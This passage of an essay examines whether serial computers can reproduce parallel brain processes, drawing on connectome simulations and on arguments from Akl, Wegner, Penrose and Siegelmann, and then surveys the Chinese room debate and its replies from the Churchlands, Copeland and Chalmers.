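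Simulating one second of activity took about five minutes on a single processor thread, which handles one stream of instructions. The simulated brain therefore ran about 300 times slower than the fly's.

When Shiu and colleagues activated the sugar-sensing neurons in the model, the signal reached a motor neuron that lifts the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. This depended on the wiring, because when they shuffled the connection strengths at random, the motor neuron fired in only 1 of 100 simulations. The model also predicted that a group of taste neurons, which researchers had linked to an attraction to low levels of salt, would make flies less likely to extend the proboscis. When the team used light to activate those neurons in living flies, the flies became less likely to respond to weak sugar solution but still responded to strong solution, as the model had predicted.

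Overall, 91% of the 164 predictions that the researchers could test were correct, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the model often predicted that nothing would happen. In the largest test, the researchers activated 106 types of neuron one at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make the fly extend its proboscis. Ten of those did, and so did four of the other 95. The model was therefore right about 101 types, while someone who guessed "no" every time would have been right about 92. Excluding this test, 84% of the model's predictions were correct.

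The mistakes came from the model, not from the serial computer. For example, its neurons are silent until stimulated, so an inhibitory neuron often has nothing to inhibit. The model also leaves out many of the chemical signals that change how neurons behave. It would make the same mistakes on a machine with a processor for every neuron. The serial program reproduces the model step by step, apart from small rounding errors, but the model only roughly resembles the fly. The researchers warned against trusting the model's exact firing rates.

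In March 2026 the company Eon Systems, where Shiu now works, connected a version of this model to a simulated body. The company describes the earlier model as "a brain without a body", as quoted in Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload*. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the new version has 139,255 neurons, and the simulated fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae. It cannot form memories, however, because its connections never change. A map published in September 2026 covers the 166,700 neurons of a male fly's central nervous system.

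Larger simulations need parallel machines to finish in a reasonable time. The University of Electro-Communications (2025) in Tokyo and the Allen Institute in Seattle simulated a whole mouse cortex, with almost ten million neurons, 26 billion synapses and 86 regions, on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. The neurons were more detailed than those in the fly simulation. Each has many compartments, and the program calculates the ion flow and voltage in every compartment, according to the Allen Institute's *One of world's most detailed virtual brain simulations*. The blog post *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025) reports that simulating one second took about 32 seconds.

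Even Fugaku did not have a processor for each neuron. According to *CerebroSim* (2026), this run used 145,728 of its computers, so each handled about 60 neurons. The paper also describes Digital Brain, a human-scale model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses on 14,012 graphics chips, or about six million neurons per chip. The CerebroSim program is for simulations with 100 trillion synapses, the number in the cost example above.

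The mouse simulation shows the cortex at rest and mainly tested whether such a large computation was possible. Anton Arkhipov, who led the Allen Institute's part of the work, told GeekWire that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. He thought simulations on the scale of a monkey's brain were now within reach, but that making them realistic would take much more experimental data. The fly model started from a map of individual synapses. Nobody has made such a map of a whole human brain, so builders of human-scale models have to estimate most connections.

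## Claims that some parallel processes escape serial computation

A serial program can reproduce a parallel system round by round because it stores the complete old state and has a rule for computing the new one. This assumes that the old state does not change while the program reads it, that each value has a finite number of digits, and that a computer can follow the rule. Several authors have described processes that they think violate one of these assumptions. If they are right and human thought depends on such a process, a serial computer cannot compute what people compute.

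### Results that depend on timing

Boucher (1997), in *Parallel machines*, argued that parallel computation is "fundamentally different" from sequential computation, and that this is a reason to doubt that AI can produce a genuinely intelligent machine. His reason was that the result of a parallel program can depend on timing. Suppose a shop's stock record shows 100, and two processors each have to add a delivery of 10. Each processor reads the record, adds 10 and writes the result back. If one finishes before the other starts, the record ends up at 120. If both read 100 before either writes, both write 110, and the record omits one delivery.

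The same parallel program can give different results on different runs, whereas the instructions of an effective method leave nothing to chance. Boucher concluded that parallel programs are not effective procedures. Since the brain works in parallel, he doubted that anyone could make a sequential computer intelligent.

But a serial machine can work out everything that might happen to the stock record. Each processor takes three steps, and the six steps can occur in 20 different orders. Two of these give 120 and the other 18 give 110. A serial program can go through them all, or choose one at random if it has to imitate a single run. Neither the serial program nor a second parallel computer of the same design can predict which processor will be faster on a particular day, since that may depend on the temperature of the chips.

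Bringsjord (2001), in *In computation, parallel is nothing, physical everything*, replied that he could prove parallelism irrelevant. He thought Boucher had glimpsed a different point, that a physical process can differ fundamentally from textbook computation, whether serial or parallel. He concluded that human cognition may be uncomputable, so he shared Boucher's doubts about AI for a different reason. This conclusion is rightly tentative, because the existence of a physical process that no Turing machine can reproduce would not show that the brain uses it. Boucher's argument also applies only to sequential computers, and present AI systems run on parallel chips.

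### Values that change too quickly to read in turn

In *Conventional or Unconventional*, Akl describes a task that he thinks only a parallel machine can do. The machine must calculate with the values that several quantities have at one moment, while all of them keep changing.

Suppose three gauges show 4, 7 and 2 at noon and change unpredictably every second, and the task is to square the noon readings. A processor takes one second to read a gauge and square the number. Three processors working in parallel get 16, 49 and 4. A single processor gets 16 from the first gauge, but by the time it reads the other two, they show 5 and 9, so it gets 25 and 81. It can't read all the gauges first and square the numbers later, because reading takes time too. It also can't work out the noon readings from the later ones, because nobody knows the rule for how the gauges change.

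This example depends on gauges that change as fast as the processor works. A processor that performs a billion steps a second could read all three long before any changed. Akl rules out faster processors by assuming that processors already run as fast as physics allows.

Even under that assumption, the serial machine lacks only the readings. If a camera photographs the gauges at noon, a single processor can take a week to process the picture and still get 16, 49 and 4. Akl counts measuring a physical quantity as computing, so on his definition the camera does part of the computation in parallel, and his conclusion follows. But the Church-Turing thesis and the simulation method concern what a machine can compute from the symbols it has, and the serial machine without the camera does not have the noon readings.

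Akl concludes that no computer is universal, because a machine with *n* processors fails when there are *n* + 1 gauges. According to *Nonuniversality explained* (2016), only a computer that could perform infinitely many operations at once would avoid this limit. A human eye also has a limited number of light-sensitive cells, so people would fail too if there were enough gauges. The argument therefore doesn't show that people have an advantage in kind over a computer with a camera.

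It also matters little for language. A printed sentence doesn't change while someone reads it. Speech vanishes, but a microphone turns it into a single series of numbers. About 16,000 numbers a second are enough for speech recognition, and a serial computer can easily store them as they arrive.

In other examples, Akl makes parallelism part of the task. *Unconventional Wisdom* (Akl, 2018) describes sorting a row of numbers into ascending order on the condition that, after every step, no three neighbours are in descending order. If the row starts as 8 7 6 5 4 3 2 1, four processors can swap four pairs at once and get 7 8 5 6 3 4 1 2, which satisfies the condition. A serial machine that swaps only the first pair gets 7 8 6 5 4 3 2 1, which violates it.

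A serial program could build the new row in a separate list and switch to it when it is complete. Every finished row would then satisfy the condition, but Akl rules this out by requiring the machine to sort the numbers where they are. Both machines can produce the sorted row, and the serial one fails only because the task requires at least three swaps in one step for this row, while a serial machine by definition makes one.

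### Conversations that are not on the tape

A Turing machine starts with its entire input on the tape, but people can't write out their side of a conversation in advance, because what they say next depends on the replies. Wegner (1997), a computer scientist, therefore argued that machines that interact with the world while they compute can do things that Turing machines cannot. He reasoned that a partner outside the machine's control can always add to any finite input on the tape. In *Interactive foundations of computing* (1998), Wegner called the claim "surprisingly easy to prove".

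In *Are There New Models of Computation* (2007), Cockshott and Michaelson replied to a later version of this argument, by Wegner and Eugene Eberbach. They imagined recording every keystroke a computer receives during its working life and feeding the recording to a second, identical computer. The second computer would go through the same states and produce the same outputs, although its input would be on a tape from the start.

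They also showed how to build an interacting machine from an ordinary Turing machine. Wherever the original machine would stop, the new one returns to its starting state, reads more input and keeps its earlier notes. The result is still a Turing machine, but one that never halts. They pointed out that Turing saw no need for a new kind of computer when he proposed testing machine intelligence by conversation in 1950.

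Wegner could object that the recording exists only after the conversation is over, but a program doesn't need it to take part. At each turn, the program needs only a rule that gives the next reply from the finite conversation so far. If that rule is computable, a Turing machine can work out every reply. Interaction therefore changes the task from answering one question to answering an open-ended series, but it doesn't make any single answer harder to compute. Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist, calls Wegner's claim a "simple misunderstanding" in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*.

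Cockshott and Michaelson did accept one practical difference. If a computer starts with a program of about 524,000 bits and never receives any input, the program is a complete description of everything it will ever produce, so its output can never contain more than about that much information. A computer that takes in outside data can accumulate more. But this difference is between isolated and connected computers, not serial and parallel ones, since a laptop with a single processor can also take in data during a conversation.

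Wegner added that Turing machines cannot handle the passage of time. The theory measures time in steps rather than seconds, but real serial computers have clocks, and if one takes three years to reply, the problem is its speed.

### Whether simultaneous events can take turns

According to course notes from the University of Edinburgh, interaction differs from concurrency, in which several processes run during the same period, only in what we choose to model. If we model both partners in a conversation, we are describing two concurrent processes.

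According to Wegner, the British computer scientist Robin Milner noticed in 1975 that sequential algorithms cannot express concurrent processes. Suppose, for example, that one program sets *x* to 2, and another sets *x* to 1 and then adds 1. Run alone, both leave *x* at 2. But if a third program sets *x* to 3 while they run, the one-step program leaves *x* at 2 or 3, while the two-step program can also leave it at 4, because the third program may act between its two steps. So to predict what a program will do alongside others, we need to know its steps as well as the output it gives alone.

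A serial machine that has those steps can still find all the possible results by trying every possible order, which computer scientists call interleaving. If A and B happen at the same time, the machine computes the result of A followed by B, and of B followed by A.

Akl offers a case in which interleaving seems to fail. Two safety procedures on an aircraft each check whether the altitude, *x*, is 0. If it is, one adds 1 to *x* and the other adds some number *y*. Otherwise, the procedure runs forever. Two processors check *x* at the same time, both find 0, and *x* ends up as *y* + 1. If a single processor completes either procedure first, *x* is no longer 0 and the other procedure never ends.

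But the processor can alternate between the procedures, making both checks before doing both additions, and get *y* + 1. Akl requires the actions to happen at the right moment in real time, and he doesn't accept a simulation that resets *x* to an earlier value. This order doesn't reset anything, but it makes one check a step later than the other, so it fails only if that delay is too long.

The same method works for the two units that copy each other. They don't swap values if each update runs as a single step, whatever the order, but they do if both units read before either writes. Interleaving gives the right result when the steps are small enough that nothing important can happen in the middle of one.

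Some researchers think interleaving leaves out whether events are independent, even when it gives the right results. Many of them follow Carl Adam Petri, a German computer scientist who developed a way of diagramming concurrent processes in the 1960s. Suppose two clerks each have to stamp a form. If they share one stamp, either can go first, but the other has to wait. If they have a stamp each, neither has to wait. The list of possible orders is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show whether the two events are independent. Their independence matters for causal equivalence and for how long the work takes, but not for which forms end up with a stamp.

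Physics also limits how much exact simultaneity can matter. No signal travels faster than light, so two events in different places at the same instant cannot affect each other, and a program can calculate them in either order. Cockshott and Michaelson used this limit to argue against the pi-calculus, a notation for communicating processes that Wegner and Eberbach had listed as more powerful than Turing machines. The calculus allows two processes to agree instantly on which will send a message and which will receive one. Suppose two identical processes some distance apart are each ready to do either, and both follow the same fixed rule. If the rule is to wait for the other to accept, both wait forever. If the rule is to accept the other's offer, they commit to two incompatible exchanges.

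### Infinitely precise quantities

Digital computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, whereas voltages in the brain seem to vary smoothly. In 1994 Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed that a neural network with infinitely precise connection strengths could compute functions that no Turing machine can.

Turing proved that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose we number all possible programs and define a connection strength, such as 0.1101..., in which the first decimal digit is 1 if program 1 eventually stops and 0 if it doesn't, the second is set the same way for program 2, and so on. The network computes whether program 1 stops by multiplying the strength by 10, which gives 1.101..., and checking whether the result is at least 1. It then removes the 1 and multiplies by 10 again to get the answer for program 2.

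All the extra power comes from the digits of the connection strengths. Siegelmann and Sontag also proved that if every strength is a ratio of whole numbers, the networks can compute exactly what Turing machines can. To set the strength in the example, someone would need to know the answers already. The logician Martin Davis objected in 2004 that such machines give uncomputable results only because their users put uncomputable numbers into them. Only a limited number of digits can affect the result of a run of any given length, so a serial machine that had those digits could reproduce the run. The extra power doesn't depend on parallelism either, because a serial machine that could store one infinitely precise number could do the same.

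The trick fails when there is noise. If the connection strength is off by 0.001, each multiplication makes the error ten times larger, so after three digits the error reaches 1 and the network's answers are worthless. In 1998 Wolfgang Maass and Pekka Orponen proved that even tiny amounts of noise at every step reduce such networks to at most the power of finite automata, machines with a fixed number of states and no tape, which can do less than a Turing machine. This is because noise blurs states that are close together, leaving only a finite number that the network can reliably tell apart.

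The following year, Maass and Sontag found that with common kinds of noise, such as Gaussian noise, the networks cannot do everything that finite automata can. For example, they cannot reliably remember whether an arbitrarily long series began with 0 or 1.

Cockshott and Michaelson calculated how precisely a physical device could store a number, taking as their example a slider whose position on a one-metre scale represents the number. Quantum mechanics limits how exactly an object's position and speed can both be fixed, so a precisely placed slider soon drifts. They found that a one-kilogram slider can store a number to about 70 bits, or roughly 21 decimal digits. Each further bit requires four times the mass, so 80 bits would take a slider of about a thousand tonnes, whereas a digital memory needs only one more cell for each bit.

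Nerve cells are much noisier than an ideal slider, so infinite precision is an implausible source of extra power in the brain. These results don't show that brains are weak, though, since a finite automaton can have an enormous number of states, and real computers also have limited memory.

### Penrose on unity and computation

Penrose (1990), summarizing his 1989 book *The Emperor's New Mind*, wrote that parallel computers are "completely equivalent" to serial ones in what they can and cannot compute. He also thought that the "oneness" of conscious thinking seemed at odds with a parallel computer, which divides work among separate processors. He is sometimes cited in support of the idea that thought is too unified for a serial machine, but he did not think that parallel hardware would help.

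He gave little evidence for this oneness. He wrote that conscious judgement seems able to survey a whole symphony or mathematical topic in an instant, citing Mozart and the mathematician Henri Poincaré as examples. The Mozart example comes from a letter that scholars now regard as a forgery.

Penrose's main argument against computers comes from mathematics. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel studied formal systems, which derive theorems from fixed axioms by fixed rules, as a program could. For any such system that includes ordinary arithmetic, he showed how to construct a sentence that in effect means "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So if the system proves only truths, it can't prove the sentence, which is therefore true. Anyone who trusts the system can follow this reasoning and see that the sentence is true.

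Penrose built on this roughly as follows:

1. Suppose mathematicians decide what is true by following an algorithm. Since they can convince one another, they all in effect follow the same one, which corresponds to some formal system F.
2. If they could recognise F as their own system and trust it, they would see that its Gödel sentence is true, although F cannot prove it. This is a contradiction.
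3. So F must be so complicated that they can never know whether it is valid.
4. But mathematicians build their proofs from simple, obvious steps, and do not rely on rules they could never understand.
5. So mathematicians do not follow an algorithm.

Penrose thought that if even mathematical judgement was not algorithmic, other conscious judgements need not be either.

In a commentary published with Penrose's article, the logician George Boolos questioned whether mathematicians can always see that a Gödel sentence is true. They can see that the one for basic arithmetic is true. But for set theory, which covers almost all of mathematics, they can see only that the sentence is true *if* set theory is consistent. Boolos asked how anyone could be sure that nobody will find a million-page proof of 0 = 1 in set theory in two hundred years. In 1902 the philosopher Gottlob Frege learned from Bertrand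 Russell that the system on which he had based arithmetic was inconsistent.

Dennett (1989), in *Review of Penrose, The Emperor's New Mind*, argued that even if no algorithm could guarantee correct judgements about mathematical truth, it would not follow that brains don't work by running algorithms. No practical algorithm guarantees checkmate in chess, because the possible games outnumber the atoms in the universe. Yet chess programs achieve checkmate very reliably by running algorithms for playing legal chess, which take chances and usually succeed. A brain might similarly run algorithms that evolved to keep an animal alive but also happen to be very good, though not perfect, at recognising mathematical truths.

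Chalmers (1995), in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics*, was willing to assume that human reasoning is fundamentally sound, meaning that, apart from slips, it leads only to truths. But he rejected step 4 because an algorithm that reproduced a mathematician's judgements might simulate a whole brain, which would not divide neatly into axioms and rules. Mathematicians could check every line of a proof and still be unable to tell whether the system that lets them do so is sound.

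Penrose offered another argument in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that does not depend on understanding F's rules. Suppose I know that I am the system F and that I am sound. Then I know that F remains sound if we add the true statement "I am F", so I know that the Gödel sentence of this larger system is true. But the larger system can't prove that sentence, although it includes everything I know. Penrose concluded that I cannot be F.

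Chalmers found this argument harder to answer, but he traced the contradiction to the assumption that I know I am sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction even if I am not a computer. Suppose I am certain that I have no false beliefs, and I read the sentence "I do not believe this sentence." If I believed it, it would be false, so I can conclude that I don't believe it. But this is what the sentence says, so I now believe it. Chalmers concluded that even if we are sound, we cannot be completely certain of it. If he is right, the contradiction gives us no reason to deny that a computer could reason as we do.

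Even if Penrose's mathematical arguments worked, he would still need a physical process that no computer can simulate. In quantum mechanics, particles can be in a superposition, a combination of several states, and a quantum computer uses this to work on many possibilities together. Dennett described the brain that Penrose had in mind as a "super-parallel" computer that searches a huge space almost instantly. But Penrose himself noted that the quantum computers described by the physicist David Deutsch cannot compute anything that a Turing machine cannot, although they are faster at some tasks.

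Penrose therefore appealed to a theory that doesn't yet exist, combining quantum mechanics and gravity. He suggested that connections between nerve cells might grow and shrink in superposition, so that the brain tries many patterns at once. When the differences between the patterns became large enough for gravity to matter, one pattern would become real, and a conscious thought would emerge. He thought the law governing this choice would be precise but not computable. No accepted physical theory contains such a law.

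Penrose wrote in 1990 that the brain is too "hot" to preserve delicate quantum states for long. With the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, he later proposed that such states might survive in microtubules, tiny tubes inside cells. The physicist Max Tegmark calculated in 2000 that superpositions there would last only about 10⁻¹³ seconds, a hundred billion times shorter than the 10 ms that a small circuit of nerve cells needs to act. Scott Hagan, Hameroff and Jack Tuszynski disputed his assumptions in 2002 and recalculated the time as 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They argued that ordered water and a gel of protein filaments around the microtubules could extend it to between 10 and 100 ms. According to Nautilus' *Roger Penrose On Why Consciousness Does Not Compute* (2017), the conventional view is that the theory is "almost certainly wrong".

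Uncomputable physics in the brain would not show that thought is uncomputable. Doyle (1990), in *Roger Penrose's The Emperor's New Mind*, gave the example of a flip-flop, an electronic circuit that stores one bit. He wrote that the equations describing its voltages are probably uncomputable, but that the digital calculations of machines built from flip-flops are computable. Chalmers argued that Penrose's proposal doesn't explain consciousness, because it is no clearer why quantum processes in microtubules should produce experience than why computation should.

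### What each claim depends on

One way to sort these claims is to ask whether a parallel digital computer could do what the serial one supposedly can't.

| Claim | What it depends on | Would a parallel digital computer do better? |
|---|---|---|
| Boucher: results vary with timing | Timing | No, it may also give a different result on each run |
| Akl: reading changing gauges | Timing | Yes, with a processor or sensor for every gauge |
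| Akl: sorting under a condition at every step | Parallelism | Yes, because the task requires simultaneous changes |
| Wegner: interaction | Input that arrives during the computation | No, a serial computer can also receive it |
| Petri's followers: independent events | Causal structure and time taken | Yes, it can finish sooner and keep the events independent |
| Siegelmann and Sontag: exact connection strengths | Precision | No |
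| Penrose: uncomputable judgement | New physics | No |

If the brain relied on infinite precision or uncomputable physics, no digital computer, serial or parallel, could reproduce what it does, so neither possibility supports an argument that serial machines fall short because they work one step at a time. The claims that favour parallel hardware concern deadlines, restrictions on the intermediate steps, or the causal structure of the process. A reader of the council sentence has to work out who feared violence before the conversation moves on, but a fast enough serial computer can meet that deadline.

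## Whether following the steps one by one amounts to understanding

If a computer works out in time who feared violence in the council sentence, it understands the sentence in the sense that it performs competently. Anyone who still denies that it understands must think that right answers are not enough for understanding, whatever steps produce them. The best-known argument for this view is John Searle's Chinese room. Searle assumes that the computer answers as well as a person would, so no test score can refute his argument.

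### The Chinese room

In the late 1970s Roger Schank's group at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. People infer that he didn't eat it. Schank's programs could make the same inference because they stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI held that such a program literally understood the story.

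Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagined doing the program's work by hand. He knows no Chinese and is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and an English rule book for matching the characters by their shapes. People outside pass in a story and some questions in Chinese. By following the rules, he passes back characters that, unknown to him, answer the questions so well that nobody outside can tell his answers from a native speaker's.

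The people outside also send him stories and questions in English, which he answers as any English speaker would. His answers are equally good in both languages, but he understands only the English. He does everything a computer running the program would do, so he concluded that no computer understands Chinese merely by running a program.

Ten years later Searle, in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, a *Scientific American* article, set out the reasoning roughly like this:

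1. A program consists of rules for handling symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have contents, since thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols according to their form is not enough to give them meaning.
4. So running a program is not enough for having a mind.

Searle meant the Chinese room to support line 3. He considered the brain a machine, so he did not claim that machines cannot think, and he left open whether something other than brain tissue could think. His argument also doesn't depend on the man in the room doing one thing at a time.

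Searle's Chinese room argument depends on the man's own report that he understands nothing. In *Harnad responds*, Harnad, a cognitive scientist who broadly accepts the argument, notes that this report is credible evidence only if meaning something is a state that a person can experience. He thinks it is, because there is something it is like to think that the cat is on the mat. So the argument concerns understanding as a conscious grasp of meaning. The room performs competently by assumption, and it could also have the right internal organisation, because Searle puts no limit on what the rule book contains.

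### Whether the whole room understands

The most common objection is the systems reply. The man is like a computer's processor, which carries out instructions but is only one part of the machine. The whole system also includes the rule book, the baskets of characters and the man's notes. On this view, the system understands Chinese even though the man does not.

Searle replied that the man could memorise the rules and characters and do all the work in his head, even outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know the Chinese word for "hamburger". Searle also thought the systems reply would attribute understanding to too many things. Someone could describe digestion as information processing, so if having the right inputs, outputs and program were enough, a stomach might understand things too.

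The computer scientist John McCarthy thought that memorising the rules changed nothing. In his draft *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article*, McCarthy (1989) pointed out that computers constantly run one program that carries out the instructions of another. He called the man's usual personality Man1 and the one that results from following the rules Man2, and held that only Man2 knows Chinese.

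The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* gives a reason to take Man2 seriously. If someone asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the reply will not describe Searle. The philosopher David Cole added that a single program could answer in both Chinese and Korean, with different memories and opinions in each language, and deny in each that it knew the other, which would be evidence of two minds, neither of them Searle's.

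Searle's best answer to the systems reply compares the two supposed subsystems in the man's head. The English one knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one has only rules about which squiggle follows which. The only reason to think the Chinese one knows more than that is that its answers are right, and the dispute is about whether right answers are enough for understanding. Searle is right that the systems reply doesn't show that the room understands. But his own argument has to show that the room doesn't understand, and he describes what the man knows about the Chinese subsystem, not what the subsystem itself knows.

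### A brain made of water pipes

Other critics proposed a program that contains no facts about restaurants and instead simulates, firing by firing, the nerve cells of a Chinese speaker reading the story. It could even consist of many programs running in parallel, which is presumably how the brain works. These critics asked how the Chinese speaker could understand the story if this machine doesn't.

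Searle answered by imagining a man who operates a huge set of water pipes, with one connection for each synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. When Chinese characters arrive, the man looks up which valves to open and close, and the answer comes out of the pipes. Searle thought it obvious that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. He argued that the program reproduces the pattern of neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce thoughts, just as a simulated fire doesn't burn down the neighbourhood.

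According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this example relies less on the man's report than on the intuition that plumbing can't understand anything. That intuition is a poor guide. Harnad remarked that he cannot imagine how a lump of neurons could think either, and neurons evidently do.

The power Searle had in mind is more specific than causal equivalence. In his example, the man moves every valve, so the valves don't act on one another as nerve cells do. But Searle would object even if they did, because he thought brains produce thoughts through their particular chemistry. According to his 1990 article, for example, certain kinds of thirst come from the firing of cells in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, in response to a substance called angiotensin II.

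### The luminous room

*Scientific American* printed Paul and Patricia Churchland's reply, *Could a Machine Think?*, alongside Searle's article. The two philosophers agreed that the room does not understand Chinese, but thought that Searle had not justified line 3. They wrote that line 3 is almost the same claim as his conclusion, and that the room only makes it look obvious.

To show how such an argument can go wrong, they invented a parallel one. In 1864 the physicist James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. A critic could have asked him to imagine a man waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays pitch black. The critic would conclude that electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

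Maxwell was right, and the critic's experiment does not refute him, because the man moves the magnet too slowly, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, to produce waves that the eye can detect. The Churchlands concluded that handling symbols might likewise be enough for meaning under the right conditions, even if watching one man with a rule book doesn't reveal how.

Searle replied that the two cases differ because electromagnetic waves have physical effects, and physicists can trace how they produce everything that light does. Symbols, considered purely as symbols, can only bring about the next step of the program. A real computer has other effects, such as heat and noise, and Searle granted that the argument does not rule out consciousness as another. But if consciousness came from the hardware, the program would not be what gave the machine a mind.

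Critics have objected that a running program is more than a set of symbols. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chalmers parodied Searle's argument by applying it to cakes. In his version, recipes are only symbols, symbols are not enough for crumbliness, and cakes are crumbly, so following a recipe is not enough to make a cake. Running a program, like following a recipe, is a physical process whose structure the instructions determine. Searle could answer that flour matters to a cake, whereas proponents of strong AI hold that a program can run on any material. Both sides would agree that a running program has physical effects, but disagree about whether the effects that matter for understanding depend only on its structure.

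Searle also argued that symbols have no meaning of their own, because people can interpret them however they like. The man in the room might get bored and decide that the characters stand for chess moves, and someone at the window might read them as predictions about the stock market.

McCarthy objected that a Chinese text of any substantial length can't also be read as being about the stock market. If someone reads the character for "dog" as "IBM" in one sentence, they must read it that way in every later sentence. The same applies to every other character, so the stock-market reading soon stops making sense. For the same reason, a coded English message in which each letter stands for another usually has only one solution if it is longer than about 20 letters. McCarthy was right about this, but Searle could reply that a coded message doesn't understand anything, even if it has only one solution.

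### The Chinese gym

Although the Churchlands defended traditional AI against Searle's argument, they expected it to fail for other reasons. Its programs took far longer than people to recognise objects, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. The programs also had trouble finding the relevant facts in a large store. The Churchlands saw more promise in networks like the brain's, where all the connections in a layer work at once, so a layer of a hundred million units takes no longer than a layer of four. They argued that Searle's argument does not apply to these networks, because they turn one pattern of activity into another without applying rules to symbols.

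Searle responded by replacing the room with a gym full of men who speak only English. The men do the work of the network's units and connections, and together they produce correct answers in Chinese. None of them knows a word of Chinese, and Searle thought the group as a whole had no way to learn what the words mean. A 1961 story by the Soviet writer Anatoly Mickevich had already used a similar idea. In it, 1,400 mathematics students in a stadium pass numbers to one another for four hours and learn the next day that they have translated a Portuguese sentence.

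The Churchlands answered that a whole brain can understand English although no single neuron does, so it doesn't matter that none of the men understands Chinese. They also argued that the gym is much too small. A human brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with an average of 1,000 connections each. With one person for each neuron and a child to run messages along each connection, the simulation needs at least 10¹⁴ people, the population of more than 10,000 Earths. They thought that if someone did organise all these people to copy a brain faithfully, the natural assumption would be that the system could think.

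The parallel arrangement is also much faster. Suppose, as in the earlier estimate for a serial computer, that every synapse needs 1,000 updates per simulated second, and that one person can do one update a second. If each of the 10¹⁴ people handles one synapse, they need 1,000 seconds, about 17 minutes, to simulate someone reading the council sentence, ignoring the time the messages take. A man working alone needs 10¹⁷ seconds, more than three billion years.

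### The argument from serial equivalence

Searle had another argument against the Churchlands, which needs no gym. It goes like this:

1. Suppose that a parallel machine understands Chinese solely because of the computation it performs.
2. A serial machine can perform any computation that a parallel machine can.
3. So a man who follows rules one at a time can perform this computation.
4. He would not come to understand Chinese by doing so.
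5. So the computation is not enough for understanding Chinese, which contradicts line 1.

Line 2 is correct if machines that go through the same rounds perform the same computation, because a serial program can reproduce every round of a parallel system. Anyone who thinks understanding also requires simultaneous steps, or physical connections between the parts, has to give up computational functionalism, the view Searle was attacking. Integrated information theory, for example, ties consciousness to physical connections. Searle allowed that a big enough gym might have a mind because of its size and complexity, but he thought this would have nothing to do with computation.

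The weak point is the step from line 4 to line 5. The philosopher Copeland (1993) objected in *The curious case of the Chinese gym* that Searle moves from a fact about the man to a conclusion about the system he belongs to. A whole can do things that its parts cannot. For example, a council can refuse someone a permit, but the clerk who types its letters can't. Copeland concluded that Searle's argument leaves open whether the system understands Chinese. He did not claim that it does, and he agreed with Searle that simply asserting this proves nothing.

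Searle could again ask the man to memorise everything, so that the system is part of him. Copeland pointed out that this requires the further premise that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can. To show that this is false, he imagined researchers who kidnap a man and install a program on a small area of his cortex, without harming his other abilities. The program proves theorems in a branch of logic that the man doesn't know. He watches the proofs appear on a screen and can't follow them, but part of his brain is producing them.

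Searle could insist that the kidnapped man can now prove the theorems, whatever the man says about it. But then Searle would also have to ignore what the man in the room says about Chinese, which his argument relies on. Searle could also say that understanding, unlike proving theorems, belongs only to a whole person. But Copeland noted that Searle did not object to saying that his own brain understands English.

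The argument also draws a conclusion about a thing from a simulation of it, and Copeland pointed out that Searle himself rejects such reasoning. Searle often remarked that a storm leaves people wet while a computer simulation of one does not. Likewise, if a man simulates a network without understanding Chinese, it doesn't follow that the network doesn't understand Chinese.

Searle has a good answer to this objection. Simulating a computation, unlike simulating a storm, reproduces the thing being simulated. A laptop that simulates a pocket calculator really adds 7 and 5. Supporters of strong AI believe that understanding is a matter of computation, so they must accept that an exact simulation of a machine that understands also understands. Searle doesn't have to share this belief to use it against them.

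Copeland accepted this for exact simulations of a computation, but he doubted that people passing coloured tokens around could exactly simulate a network with perhaps 10¹⁵ connections. He thought we shouldn't trust our intuitions about a world so different from ours that they could. The same doubt applies to the man who memorises the network. Learning 10¹⁴ connection strengths at one per second would take him more than three million years, and nobody has experience of what goes on in a mind that could do this.

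Such practical limits weaken the intuition behind the argument but not its logic, because an exact serial simulation is possible in principle. A computational functionalist therefore can't say that the parallel machine understands but its serial copy doesn't. They can only deny that the man's ignorance settles whether the serial copy understands, which Copeland's objection about parts and wholes allows them to do.

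### Rules that work below the level of meaning

Chalmers agreed with Searle that serial and parallel machines can do the same things, and that running a network in parallel does not avoid the Chinese room argument. In *Subsymbolic Computation and the Chinese Room*, Chalmers (1992) argued that what matters instead is whether a program's rules act directly on the items that have meaning or on smaller items that have none.

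A traditional AI program might use the symbol COUNCIL to stand for a council. If a programmer changes it to APPLE everywhere, the program works exactly as before, because nothing in the symbol itself relates to councils. The computer stores the symbol as a pattern of bits, but those bits always move together and serve only as a label. The man in the room is in much the same position, since the Chinese characters mean nothing to him.

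In many neural networks, a pattern of activity across many units represents each thing, and no single unit stands for anything. Suppose a network represents a council as 1101, a committee as 1100 and an apple as 0011, and has learned to predict that councils and committees make decisions. If we swap the patterns for councils and apples, it will predict that apples make decisions. We could correct this by adjusting the connections, but the network uses the same connections for committees, so it would start making mistakes about them. The pattern for a council therefore can't be an arbitrary label, because its similarity to other patterns affects what the network does.

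Chalmers's distinction is separate from the one between serial and parallel machines. The two-unit network that settled on who feared violence can update both units at once, but each unit stands for one reading of the sentence, so on his account it is no different from a traditional program. A serial computer that simulates a network with patterns spread over many units does differ from a traditional program for him, because its rules apply to individual numbers that nobody expects to mean anything on their own.

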